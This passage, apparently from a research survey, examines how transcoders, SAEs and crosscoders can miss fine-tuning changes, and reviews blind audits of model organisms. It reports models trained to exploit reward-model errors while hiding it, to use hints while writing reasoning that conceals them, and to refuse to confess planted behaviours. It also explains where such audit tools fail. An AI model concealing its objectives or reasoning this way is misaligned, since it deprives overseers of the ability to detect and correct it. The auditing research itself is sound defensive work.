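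Ameisen and colleagues had hoped that making a CLT reconstruct every layer, not just the final output, would keep its mechanism close to the model's. The toy CLT did reconstruct the state after each step, but nothing required it to compute the second state from the first.

### Why training favours the shortcut

The cause is the way CLT training charges for latents. Suppose a latent with strength 1 writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers. The usual penalty depends on the length of all these vectors joined end to end:

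√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √N

For 16 layers, that is 4. Sixteen separate latents, each writing a vector of length 1 to its own layer, would cost 16.

The tanh function in Anthropic's penalty can widen the gap, because one strongly active latent adds about 1 to the penalty no matter how many layers it writes to, while 16 strongly active latents add about 16.

The same arithmetic applies to the toy network. On the traced input, a faithful description needs three active latents, for e, h and i, at a total cost of 3. The lookup latent writes all three values and costs √3, or about 1.7. (These figures use the raw values. Lange and colleagues standardised the activations, which changes the exact costs.)

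The shortcut adds little to the penalty, according to Lange and colleagues, because a CLT already needs active first-layer latents to reproduce the first layer's output, and those same latents can have decoders for later layers. But imitating a deep computation in a single step usually takes many more units, so the size of the dictionary still sets a limit. The 32 latents per layer were generous for a problem with 16 possible inputs. Real models have far more cases to cover, so a complete lookup table may be out of reach.

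TopK barely penalizes extra decoders, because it limits only the number of active latents. A latent counts once whether it writes to one layer or to 36. The Cross-Layer TopK that Zhuo and colleagues used may even favor latents that write to many layers, because it ranks each latent by the combined length of everything it writes. If two latents are equally active and one writes equally to 16 layers while the other writes to only one, the first scores four times as high. The pressure toward writing to many layers should be weaker with Per-Layer TopK, which reserves ten places in every layer, so places left empty in later layers can't be used elsewhere.

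### Signs of skipping in language models

If the argument is right, CLTs should activate more latents in early layers than PLTs do. Lange and colleagues tested this by training both kinds on GPT-2 Small, with 10,000 latents per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active. The CLT's first layer often had over three times as many active latents as its later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers in every layer. They trained the PLTs jointly, with one loss summed over all layers, so the difference doesn't come from training each layer separately.

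Zhuo and colleagues' larger CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base show a milder version of this. With Cross-Layer TopK, the third layer had 13.8 active latents per token, almost as many as the busiest middle layer, although the early layers are much easier to reconstruct. They attribute this, and the small number of active latents in the last layers, to how easily early latents can write to later layers, as Lange and colleagues would. But between layers 5 and 27, the number of active latents closely followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct, with a correlation of 0.85. Their JumpReLU CLT also peaked in the middle of the model, at 28.5 latents. These CLTs may skip some steps, but they have not moved most of the computation to the first layers.

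Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using a CLT and a set of PLTs that other researchers had trained. They added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer, over dozens of prompts. The total grew steadily with depth with the PLTs, while nearly all of it came from the first two layers with the CLT.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a CLT graph attributes everything a latent writes, at any depth, to the layer where the latent reads. If the model creates a feature early and later layers only strengthen it, even a perfectly faithful CLT will also attribute the effect to an early layer. Lange and colleagues call this evidence indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

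Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case in their Copenhagen example. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, which starts a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark latents that reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange. If the exchange also happens in the model, the CLT is unfaithful there.

CLTs don't always lose intermediate steps. A 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations describes several cases of multi-step reasoning in Anthropic's CLT graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also describes a graph for Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Latents for Texas activate first, followed by latents that promote "Austin", while other paths go straight from Dallas to Austin. A model may well use both routes, but when a CLT graph shows a direct path, an auditor can't tell from the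 graph alone whether the model takes that shortcut or the dictionary introduced it.

### Two explanations of the MIT licence

The MIT licence, a standard text attached to much software, includes the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B has memorised the licence and predicts "sell" with near certainty. Lange and colleagues asked whether the model only retrieves the memorised word or also uses general patterns of language.

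In the PLT graph, one group of latents promotes forms of the word "sell", and another fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together they make "sell" almost certain. On this account, the model uses its ordinary grammar, and memorisation adds a correction.

In the CLT graph, the latents that promote "sell" connect mostly to latents in the first two layers, which identify individual tokens or fire on nearly everything. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense latents. Someone with only this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the phrase and did not use grammar.

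To check that the present-tense latents were real, Lange and colleagues generated 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The latents fired in the expected places on 11 of the 20 prompts with lists and on none of the controls. Steering against them at modest strength changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". It had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up, which the model can't have memorised.

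Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT could still be right. The model might use a shallow lookup for the licence, and the structure in between might be an artefact of the PLTs. The steering results are evidence against part of this explanation, because they show that the direction affects the model's grammar in new text as well as in the licence. They don't show how much the direction normally contributes to the memorised "sell", because steering with a negative strength removes a latent's contribution and also pushes the output the other way.

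### A transcoder that memorises

A PLT can't jump over a layer, but it can replace the computation inside one with something else. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example with a single layer that computes the absolute value of each number in a vector:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

On random sparse inputs, a transcoder learned exactly these two latents for each number. Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was copies of one vector, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra latent that recognises p and outputs p. The ordinary latents for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer fired on p.

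The original layer does not treat the repeated data point p differently from other inputs. The transcoder memorises p because activating one latent instead of three lowers its sparsity penalty. Memorisation requires both repeated data and pressure towards sparsity, and Olah found that it depended on the product of the two.

Reconstruction on p is correct, so the fault appears only when the input changes. Suppose the memorising latent outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) in each of the first three coordinates. On p, this gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the real layer gives (0.9, 1, 1), but the latent gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because it uses the same sum for three values that the layer treats independently.

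Fine-tuning data is often narrow and repetitive, so a transcoder trained on it may memorise documents that the model itself did not. A latent that recognises one training document therefore doesn't prove that the model memorised it.

Researchers had earlier found neurons in GPT-2 Small that help it complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a CLT on the same model and found latents that promote larger numbers, as the neurons do. But some were much narrower, including one that contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14 and another that contributed only when it was 11. These latents look more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison between years. Goodfire chose the latents with a single prompt, and more prompts might have given a cleaner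 result.

The mismatch in Olah's example can be measured with the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLP blocks they replace in Anthropic's 18-layer research model. The two appeared to agree less as the transcoders grew. Ameisen and colleagues similarly found that larger CLTs predicted the effects of perturbations less accurately. If this holds generally, training a larger dictionary can reduce reconstruction error while making the mechanism less faithful.

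*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) made the same kind of comparison for six Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, on Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders agreed with the real Jacobian less than a replacement made from the MLP block's own neurons did, by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Nearly all of their agreement came from latents that closely resembled single neurons.

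### Whether the mechanism matters if the output is right

When Lange and colleagues posted their work online, one reader pointed out that a single layer can compute the Boolean function and asked whether it matters that the CLT misses a step. Lange answered that a CLT is meant to show researchers how the model solved the task, and a CLT that uses one step doesn't do that when the model used two, even if its reconstruction is perfect.

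Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying the toy network on values other than 1 and −1. Nobody has reported the result for the trained CLT, but it is easy to work out for a clean lookup table whose latents fire above 3. Let a = 1.5, b = −1, and c = d = 1. The real network gives e = 1.5 and i = 0.5, a partly "true" answer even though c and d are equal. No sum in the lookup table exceeds 2.5, so the table gives i = 0. The CLT's description would therefore not predict the real network's mistake.

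Lange thought the test was worth running on language models too, but argued that a faithful description must do more than predict correctly. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly using different methods, and a faithful description would have to distinguish them. To predict what a model will do when it meets an unknown trigger, an auditor needs a description that is correct on unfamiliar inputs. The description must also get the model's steps right for the auditor to know which part of the model to examine.

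A third criticism was that the licence case might show only that one CLT missed one middle-layer feature. Lange replied that missing such features was the problem, and that the training loss encourages it. The loss argument suggests the omission was more than an accident, but the team had only one detailed case and was still working on others.

### Proposed remedies

Lange and colleagues think the most promising quick fix is to add up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors and taking the length of the result. For a latent that writes to 16 layers with vectors each of length 1, the sparsity penalty would then be weighted by 16 instead of 4, the same as for 16 separate latents.

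One reader had already tried this while training CLTs for Qwen 3. It had little effect on how active latents were spread across layers, and it widened the range of decoder lengths, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. The tanh may explain the small effect, since a strongly active latent adds about 1 to the penalty however its decoder length is calculated. The trial was informal and measured only where latents were active, so it doesn't rule out an improvement in faithfulness.

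Limiting how far a latent can write would block the longest jumps. If each latent wrote to only five layers, an 80-layer model would also need about 400 decoders instead of 3,240. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list the same idea as an open question, mainly because it would reduce the number of decoders. A latent could still skip a step within its five layers, and a feature that does persist across more layers would need several latents.

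Lange and colleagues also suggest penalising large differences between layers in the number of active latents, though this could make a CLT learn spurious latents for layers that do very little. Their other proposal is to reward latents whose activity follows that of real neurons. They had not tested either idea.

Olah tried a penalty on the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's. Calculating the full matrices would take a lot of computation, so training compares their effects on random vectors. In the absolute-value model, this removed the memorising latent, though some of the other latents remained slightly inaccurate. A transcoder might lower the penalty in an unintended way, by using latents that are barely active but have very large weights. An exact match may also be undesirable, because a neuron that helps to represent several features adds small effects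 unrelated to the feature in use.

A more radical option replaces transcoder latents with small matrices that switch on only for certain inputs. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues call this a sparse mixture of linear transforms. With the same number of active units, it matched the real Jacobians substantially better than transcoders. The comparison covered only single MLP blocks, so it addresses the kind of error Olah describes, not skipped layers.

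### Searching for a hidden step

Suppose a fine-tuned model writes insecure code for one company. It might first infer from small clues that the user works there, and then act on that conclusion. A CLT graph could link the clues directly to the insecure code, with no latent for the inference. The auditor would see unrelated word associations and might never learn that the model infers where its users work. A missing intermediate latent in a CLT graph is therefore poor evidence that the model has no intermediate step.

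Skipping can also hide what fine-tuning changed. Suppose fine-tuning disables the neuron in the Boolean network that writes e. On the traced input, the second layer now receives only h = 1, so i falls from 1 to 0. The PLT's second-layer latent reads e, f, g and h, so it stops firing, and an auditor can see that something upstream has changed. The CLT's active latents read only a, b, c and d, which are the same as before, so they all fire exactly as they did in the original network, and the entire change appears as reconstruction error.

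An auditor who relies on a CLT should therefore also run PLTs or SAEs on the middle layers and look for latents with no counterpart in the CLT graph. PLTs can also show structure that the model doesn't have, so a mismatch only indicates where to test the model itself.

Lange and colleagues recommend removing the suspected intermediate feature from the later MLP block's input and checking whether the behaviour persists. In the Boolean network, hiding e, f, g and h from the second layer makes i disappear, although the CLT implies that i should be unaffected. The test is easy there because every value has its own direction. In a language model, the auditor first needs a good estimate of the feature's direction, and removing it may disturb other features that overlap with it.

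## What reconstruction error hides

A cross-layer transcoder can mislead an auditor even when its reconstruction is perfect. In practice, dictionaries always leave something out, which may include the change the auditor is looking for. Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is a poor indicator of such an omission because it averages over all the text.

### Rare features and average scores

Suppose fine-tuning adds a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 20% of the activation's variance on those tokens. If every token has about the same variance, the feature's share of the total is

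20% ÷ 10,000 = 0.002%

If a dictionary with an FVU of 20% lost this feature completely, its FVU would rise to 20.002%. Retraining the dictionary from a different random seed would probably change the FVU by more than that. But on the tokens where the feature is active, the error would double from 20% to 40% of the variance.

Backdoor triggers are usually rare in ordinary text, so an auditor looking for one faces this problem directly.

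A dictionary can reconstruct data well without finding most of the features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, some active much more often than others. The dictionaries had 3,200 latents, enough for one per direction. BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries explained up to 71% of the variance, but only 7% to 9% of the directions had a latent pointing close to them (cosine similarity above 0.8). Nearly all of these were among the most frequently active directions. Other designs recovered up to 43% of the directions. The test was severe, since 32 random directions per dimension overlap heavily.

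A few extreme tokens can also dominate the average. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found that in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of an SAE's reconstruction error. These tokens have enormous activations, and the researchers excluded any token whose activation had a squared length over 20 times the layer's median. An FVU that includes such tokens mostly measures how well the dictionary reconstructs them, so an auditor should check whether a published figure includes them.

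### Why FVUs with different targets can't be ranked

FVU divides the squared error by the variance of the target. That variance is usually much larger for a residual-stream SAE than for a transcoder, which predicts only what one MLP block adds. Suppose the residual stream has a variance of 100 and the block's output has a variance of 4. An SAE with an FVU of 10% leaves a squared error of 10, and a transcoder with an FVU of 30% leaves 1.2. The SAE has the lower FVU, but its squared error is 2.5 times the variance of the block's output.

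A model crosscoder's FVU mostly measures how well it reconstructs the activity that both models share. Suppose each model's activation has a variance of 100, and the difference between the two activations has an average squared length of 2. If a crosscoder gives both models the same reconstruction, halfway between their activations, its squared error averages 0.5 per model, so its FVU is 1 ÷ 200 = 0.5%. This is an excellent score, even though the crosscoder represents none of the difference. A diff-SAE that also represented none of it would have an FVU of 100%.

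Even a single dictionary can have two reconstruction scores, depending on the target it is measured against. *ReSAE* (2026) removes the part of each layer's activation that a linear map can predict from an earlier layer, then trains an SAE on what remains. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained 70% to 83% of the variance in their own target and 78% to 86% of the variance in the original activation. Both ranges are below what ordinary SAEs achieved on the original activation, but the new SAEs preserved the model's predictions better when the researchers replaced several layers at once.

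The formula matters too. *SharedSAE* trains with an error that it divides by each token's squared length before averaging, but reports a score that adds up the errors first and divides once. Take two tokens with squared lengths of 1 and 99 and squared errors of 0.5 and 2. Averaging the two ratios gives 26%, while dividing the total error by the total squared length gives 2.5%. (The reported score also subtracts the mean activation, which changes the denominator again.)

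Scores based on predictions have a similar problem. The usual one is called "loss recovered":

loss recovered = (loss with activation deleted − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss with activation deleted − normal loss)

Some researchers delete an activation by setting it to zero, and others by setting it to its average. Suppose the normal loss is 3 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.3. If deletion raises the loss to 12 with zeros and 8 with the average, the same dictionary recovers 97% of the increase in loss when zeros are used and 94% when the average is used.

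Researchers often call whatever a dictionary fails to explain its "dark matter", but Shi and colleagues point out that published figures for it measure three different things. Some give a share of variance, and others give the share of influence in an attribution graph that passes through error nodes. Anthropic's case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku give the share of prompts tried, about a quarter, on which the researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight. These figures can't be converted into one another. An auditor can use the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) to compare dictionaries with the same target, text and formula, but has to compare different kinds of dictionary by what they reveal about a known change.

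### Whether the error is only noise

In GPT-2 Small, SAE reconstruction error changes the model's predictions more than random error of the same size, so an auditor can't dismiss it as noise. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024), Wes Gurnee replaced residual-stream activations with their SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points at the same distance from the originals. He measured the change in next-token predictions using KL divergence, and it was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the reconstructions, depending on the layer.

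The gap remained when Gurnee changed one token at a time, so it didn't come only from errors building up over a text. It also remained after he corrected for the reconstructed vectors being too short. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, it was much smaller, at 0.9 to 1.7 times. The result worried researchers because it suggested SAEs made systematic mistakes about things the model uses.

Part of the explanation is that a random direction is a very weak test. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, it is almost at right angles to any direction that later layers read, so the model hardly reacts to it. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, used a more realistic comparison. They moved the original activation the same distance in the direction of the difference between two activations from other texts, or between two artificial activations with the same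 statistics. If activations are sums of features, such a difference is a mixture of features that the model uses.

Changing a mixture of features by the same amount as the SAE error generally moved the model's predictions about as far as the error did. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers. SAE errors therefore no longer look unusually harmful, but they don't look like harmless noise either.

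### Predictable error and missing features

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of the error depends on the activation in a simple way. For activation x and error e, they fitted the matrix B that best predicts e from x, and split the error in two:

linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = e − Bx

A missing feature should appear in the linear part of the error. In the made-up example with recipes and children, the dictionary had no latent for children, and the activation (4.2, 1.6) left an error of (0, 1.6). A matrix that sets the activation's first number to zero and keeps the second predicts this error exactly.

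Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the linear fit explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, averaged over its dimensions. Shrinkage alone can't explain this. If the SAEs had only made every activation too short, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, but their cosine similarity was about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each of the linear and nonlinear parts of one SAE's error. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. This fits the idea that the linear error contains more features the original SAE hadn't learned. But the differences are small, and Shi and colleagues caution that predictable error isn't necessarily made up of features a person could understand.

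Larger dictionaries remove some of the error. For SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active latents, the fitted trend is

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^−0.317

This gives about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for 1 million, and never falls below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation, so a different training method might go below it. At the middle layers Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the nonlinear part of the error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew. Large SAEs also mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly as small ones did, so an auditor who moves to a larger dictionary of the same kind shouldn't expect it to capture everything the smaller one missed.

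On average, both parts of the error raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size, but some directions matter far more than others. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which Gurnee and others split a model's representation of a concept into two parts. One part combined a few directions that strongly affect which words the model produces, and typically held only 6% to 7% of the variance. When this part was replaced with the same part of another concept's representation, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the much larger remainder was replaced. The experiments didn't test whether an SAE would lose the important part, but they show that a small error could contain most of what drives a behaviour.

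### Safety-relevant information in the error

Later studies looked for particular kinds of information in the error. A common tool is a linear probe, which multiplies an activation by learned weights w to decide whether some property is present. Because the score is a weighted sum, it divides exactly between the reconstruction and the error:

w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that the reconstruction preserved only 26% of a published probe's margin, which is how far the probe's score falls to one side of the decision boundary. The other 74% was in the reconstruction error. The paper then tested switching off the 50 latents that best reproduced the probe's output. This flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions when it read the reconstruction, but only 2.1% when it read the real activation. An auditor who looked only at the reconstruction could think they had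 removed the property from the model when nearly all of it was still there. The probe result shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

In *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026), probes on SAE latents were worse at recognising jailbreak prompts than probes on the raw activations. The table gives AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random jailbreak above a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

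| | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

Rahman attributes the gap to SAE training, which discards directions that have little variance but separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. One of the main directions in what he calls the safety subspace accounted for 13% of the variance in the reconstruction and 58% of the variance in the error.

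Some of the gap probably has another cause. A score of 0.477 is slightly worse than guessing, which suggests that the probe learned patterns that didn't hold on new prompts. Probes that read the latents and the raw activations together recovered between 88% and 106% of the raw probe's performance. Results below 100% can't come from missing information, because these probes also had the raw activations. The thousands of extra inputs apparently made them harder to train.

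Latents can omit information that is easy to read from the activations, but they can also help detect unsafe text when nobody has labelled examples of it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trained detectors on safe text only to flag anything unusual. Switching one detector from raw activations to SAE latents raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters.

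A missing latent is weak evidence that a model lacks a feature. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) ran a base model's SAE on the instruction-tuned version and found several latents related to refusal, but none that marked confabulation, where a model invents an answer. The SAE explained only half of the variance, and the researchers note that a signal could exist without a latent for it. The SAE's training text also matters. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) cites earlier work that found latents for refusal in SAEs trained on chats but not in those trained on pre-training text.

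Errors can also contain information that later latents depend on. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* studied how Gemma 2 2B chooses the verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which should be "go", not "goes". Replacing the residual-stream errors at the last word with their averages, in all but the last two layers, reduced performance to 0.13, where 1 is the model's normal performance. Restoring about 25 latents in layer 18 or 19 to their normal values then raised it to roughly 0.75 to 0.85. The model evidently needed the errors from earlier layers to compute these latents properly.

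One explanation is that the errors hold intermediate results that the SAEs have no latents for. A reader suggested instead that removing the errors produces activations so unusual that later layers stop working normally. But replacing the errors with those from a sentence that needed the other verb form made that form more likely, which suggests that the errors carry information about the particular sentence. An auditor could therefore find the latent that drives a behaviour and still be unable to explain what activates it.

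### Patching the error from one model to another

All of these studies looked at the error in a single model. For an audit, the more important question is how much of the change from fine-tuning is in the error. Minder and colleagues tested this with their crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B. With x as the base model's activation and y as the chat model's, the difference between the models divides into a part that the crosscoder reconstructs and a part that it doesn't:

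y − x = (ŷ − x̂) + ((y − ŷ) − (x − x̂))

They added each part separately to the base model's activations, as in their test of chat-only latents.

Over full responses, all the latents together closed 59% of the gap with the chat model's predictions, slightly less than the reconstruction error did. Over the second through tenth tokens, the latents closed 78%, and the error did more than twice as badly. Minder and colleagues conclude that their crosscoders capture how the chat model frames a response but capture the rest less well.

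An auditor can therefore trust crosscoder latents more for behaviour that appears at the start of an answer, such as refusing a request. A model that begins a coding task normally and adds a security hole 40 lines later could be harder to catch. The experiment measured average KL divergence on ordinary chats, so it doesn't show which behaviours the latents missed. The two parts' effects also add up to more than 100%, so the 41% figure can't be read as the error's share of the change.

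FVU gave little indication of how much of the change each crosscoder had captured. The L1 crosscoder's FVU was about three points higher than the BatchTopK crosscoder's, but its latents closed almost exactly the same share of the gap. The diff-SAE that Dumas and colleagues trained on the same models left much less of the change in its error, which closed only 30% of the gap. For comparing these two models, the choice of reconstruction target mattered far more than a few points of FVU.

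### A frozen dictionary as an alarm

An auditor can take a dictionary that fits the original model, run the fine-tuned model's activations through it without retraining it, and look for places where the reconstruction error has grown. New activity that the dictionary has no latents for should appear there, and the auditor doesn't have to know what that activity represents.

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned them. The resulting model organism answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without. Singhal and Kumar then ran its activations through the Gemma Scope 2 cross-layer transcoders, which Google had trained on the original model.

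The error grew most in layers 20 to 23, where Singhal and Kumar think training concentrated the new computation. They also found two latents, in layers 12 and 15, that were active on every tested prompt in the fine-tuned model and on none in the original. They think these latents may be part of the circuit that hides the hint.

However, the transcoders couldn't separate the use of hints from harmless changes in answer format. The signal specific to hints was about ten times smaller than the total change. An auditor who didn't already know about the hints would have seen that the model had changed, and roughly where, but not that it was hiding anything. The two latents might also respond to the new format rather than to hints, since they fire on every tested prompt.

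The pattern of error was also nearly the same whether the hint was right or wrong, with a correlation of 0.971. This is weak evidence about how the concealment works, although Singhal and Kumar regard it as proof that the model conceals hints regardless of their content. A large format change present in both conditions would produce a high correlation by itself. If the shared change has ten times the standard deviation of an unrelated part specific to each condition, the expected correlation is 10² ÷ (10² + 1²), or 0.99.

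The layer where reconstruction error rises may also not be the layer that fine-tuning changed. The transcoders were trained on the original model's activations. If fine-tuning changes an early layer, later blocks receive inputs that differ from that training data, and their transcoders may fail even though the blocks haven't changed. The transcoder adapters of Hu and colleagues are better suited to finding where the change began.

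A frozen dictionary's reconstruction error can also stay low when fine-tuning has changed something important, so a low average error is no evidence that a model hasn't changed. If fine-tuning makes an existing feature fire in new situations, the error hardly changes because the dictionary already has a latent for that feature. OpenAI's toxic persona latent belonged to an SAE trained on the base model, so an auditor would have found the change in the latent's activity and not necessarily in the error. A base-model dictionary may still work well even after full chat-tuning. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) used base-model SAEs on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and found that they preserved its predictions well across all layers.

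### Checks an auditor can run

The simplest check is to calculate the error for each token or prompt and read the text where it is highest. In the rare-feature example, the trigger tokens would stand out with an error of 40%, even though the average barely moved. But many tokens are hard to reconstruct for ordinary reasons, so a long list of high-error tokens will be mostly these. Engels and colleagues could predict 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error from the activation alone, and they excluded the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily.

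For a baseline, the auditor can run the original model on the same text with the same dictionary. The auditor should compare the two models' error vectors rather than just their lengths, because errors of the same length can point in different directions. If the original model's error on a token is (0, 1) and the fine-tuned model's is (0, −1), both errors have length 1, but the distance between them is 2.

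To separate a suspected behaviour from general changes such as a new answer format, the auditor can compare the models on prompts with and without the suspected trigger. Suppose the original model's error is 20 without a hint and 21 with one, and the fine-tuned model's is 30 and 32. Fine-tuning raised the error by about 10 overall, but the part specific to hints is

(32 − 30) − (21 − 20) = 1

This removes changes that affect all prompts equally. A second model that learned the same format without hints would be a better control, if the auditor can train one. Both comparisons require a suspicion to test. The signal is so small that the auditor would also need many prompts to distinguish it from chance.

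An auditor who has labelled examples of the behaviour can use a probe to check whether the dictionary has lost the relevant information. Splitting one probe's score between the reconstruction and the error, as in the 26% and 74% result, is better than training a separate probe on the error and measuring its accuracy. If a feature has strength 2 and the SAE reconstructs it at 1.8, the remaining 0.2 could be enough for a probe on the error to detect the feature every time, even though the latents have captured 90% of it.

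An auditor without labelled examples can train a second SAE on the reconstruction error. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) does this for specialised subjects. It freezes the first SAE, trains a second to reconstruct what the first misses on text from a given subject, and adds the two outputs. The first SAE's latents therefore keep their meanings. In an audit, the second SAE could be trained on the first's errors on the fine-tuned model's activations, and the auditor could check which of its latents are inactive on the errors from the original model. A rare trigger would still have to appear often enough in the training text for a latent to learn it.

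Probes and extra latents show what information the error contains. To test whether the behaviour depends on the error, the auditor can replace the fine-tuned model's activations with their reconstructions, check whether the behaviour survives, and then add the error back. If the behaviour survives without the error, the latents are enough to produce it. If it disappears, the error may contain something essential, or the reconstruction may just have disrupted the model. Moving the activations as far as the reconstruction does, but along the difference between two unrelated activations, as Lee and Heimersheim did, helps to distinguish these two explanations. The auditor should measure the behaviour itself, such as how often the model writes insecure code, because KL divergence averaged over all tokens can hide a rare behaviour just as FVU hides a rare feature.

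## Audits of models with planted behaviours

In most tests of dictionaries, including the one in *Delta-Crosscoder*, the researchers knew what they had planted and could recognise a relevant latent. In a blind audit, a person or an AI agent receives a model with an unknown behaviour and has to identify that behaviour using the tools provided.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known blind audit, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Language models are often trained to score well with a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings. Reward models make systematic errors, which a language model can learn to exploit. The researchers invented 52 such errors, taught a model about them, and trained it to exploit errors of this kind while hiding that it was doing so. For example, the model added chocolate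 to recipes where it didn't belong. The auditors had to discover both the model's habits and the objective behind them.

Three of the four teams succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts.

Some of the teams used SAEs, but the successful teams also had the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the SAEs helped. That data included documents that openly described the reward-model errors, so an auditor who searched for the right topic could have found the answer without an SAE. SAEs alone seem to have been insufficient, since *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that auditors using SAEs and other earlier tools had not found the root cause without the training data.

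People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore reran it with an AI agent that could chat with the model, search the training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel, and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance, would succeed at least once 43% of the time. Combining many runs did no better, so either the runs make the same mistakes or the combining step sometimes discards the right answer.

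Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to the agent winning the auditing game. This is better evidence for interpretability than the game with human auditors, since researchers can run an agent repeatedly with different tools. But Anthropic also developed the agent on this game, so its success rate may not carry over to other models. Anthropic also warns that the agent fails in ways people don't, so it may need different tools from a human auditor.

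An agent using a newer tool, a natural language autoencoder, solved the game without the training data by identifying the root cause of the model's behaviour. The tool describes an activation in sentences instead of a list of latents. Because a full language model writes these descriptions, they can include inferences that go beyond what the activation contains.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended natural language autoencoders to read several layers and token positions, and reduced their false claims. Together, these changes improved results on auditing tasks. Every score improved early in training, but training for longer could make results worse on some of these tasks.

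### AuditBench

A single model organism can't show whether a tool works in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, covering 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others depend on the context. For example, some models give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and others favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

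For each behaviour, the researchers trained half the models on chats that demonstrated it and half on 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. They then used two methods to train all the models not to confess to it. One method also penalised confessions directly, and the models it produced were harder to audit.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time. It had no access to either the original model or the training data. The table shows how often at least one of its guesses was right.

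| Tools available in addition to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from an automated behavioural auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

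Text completion removes the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. User sampling, which Marks and colleagues introduced, makes the model write the user's message instead of the assistant's. Prefilling supplies the first words of an answer. None of these methods requires access to activations. They helped only when a second model generated 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the answers.

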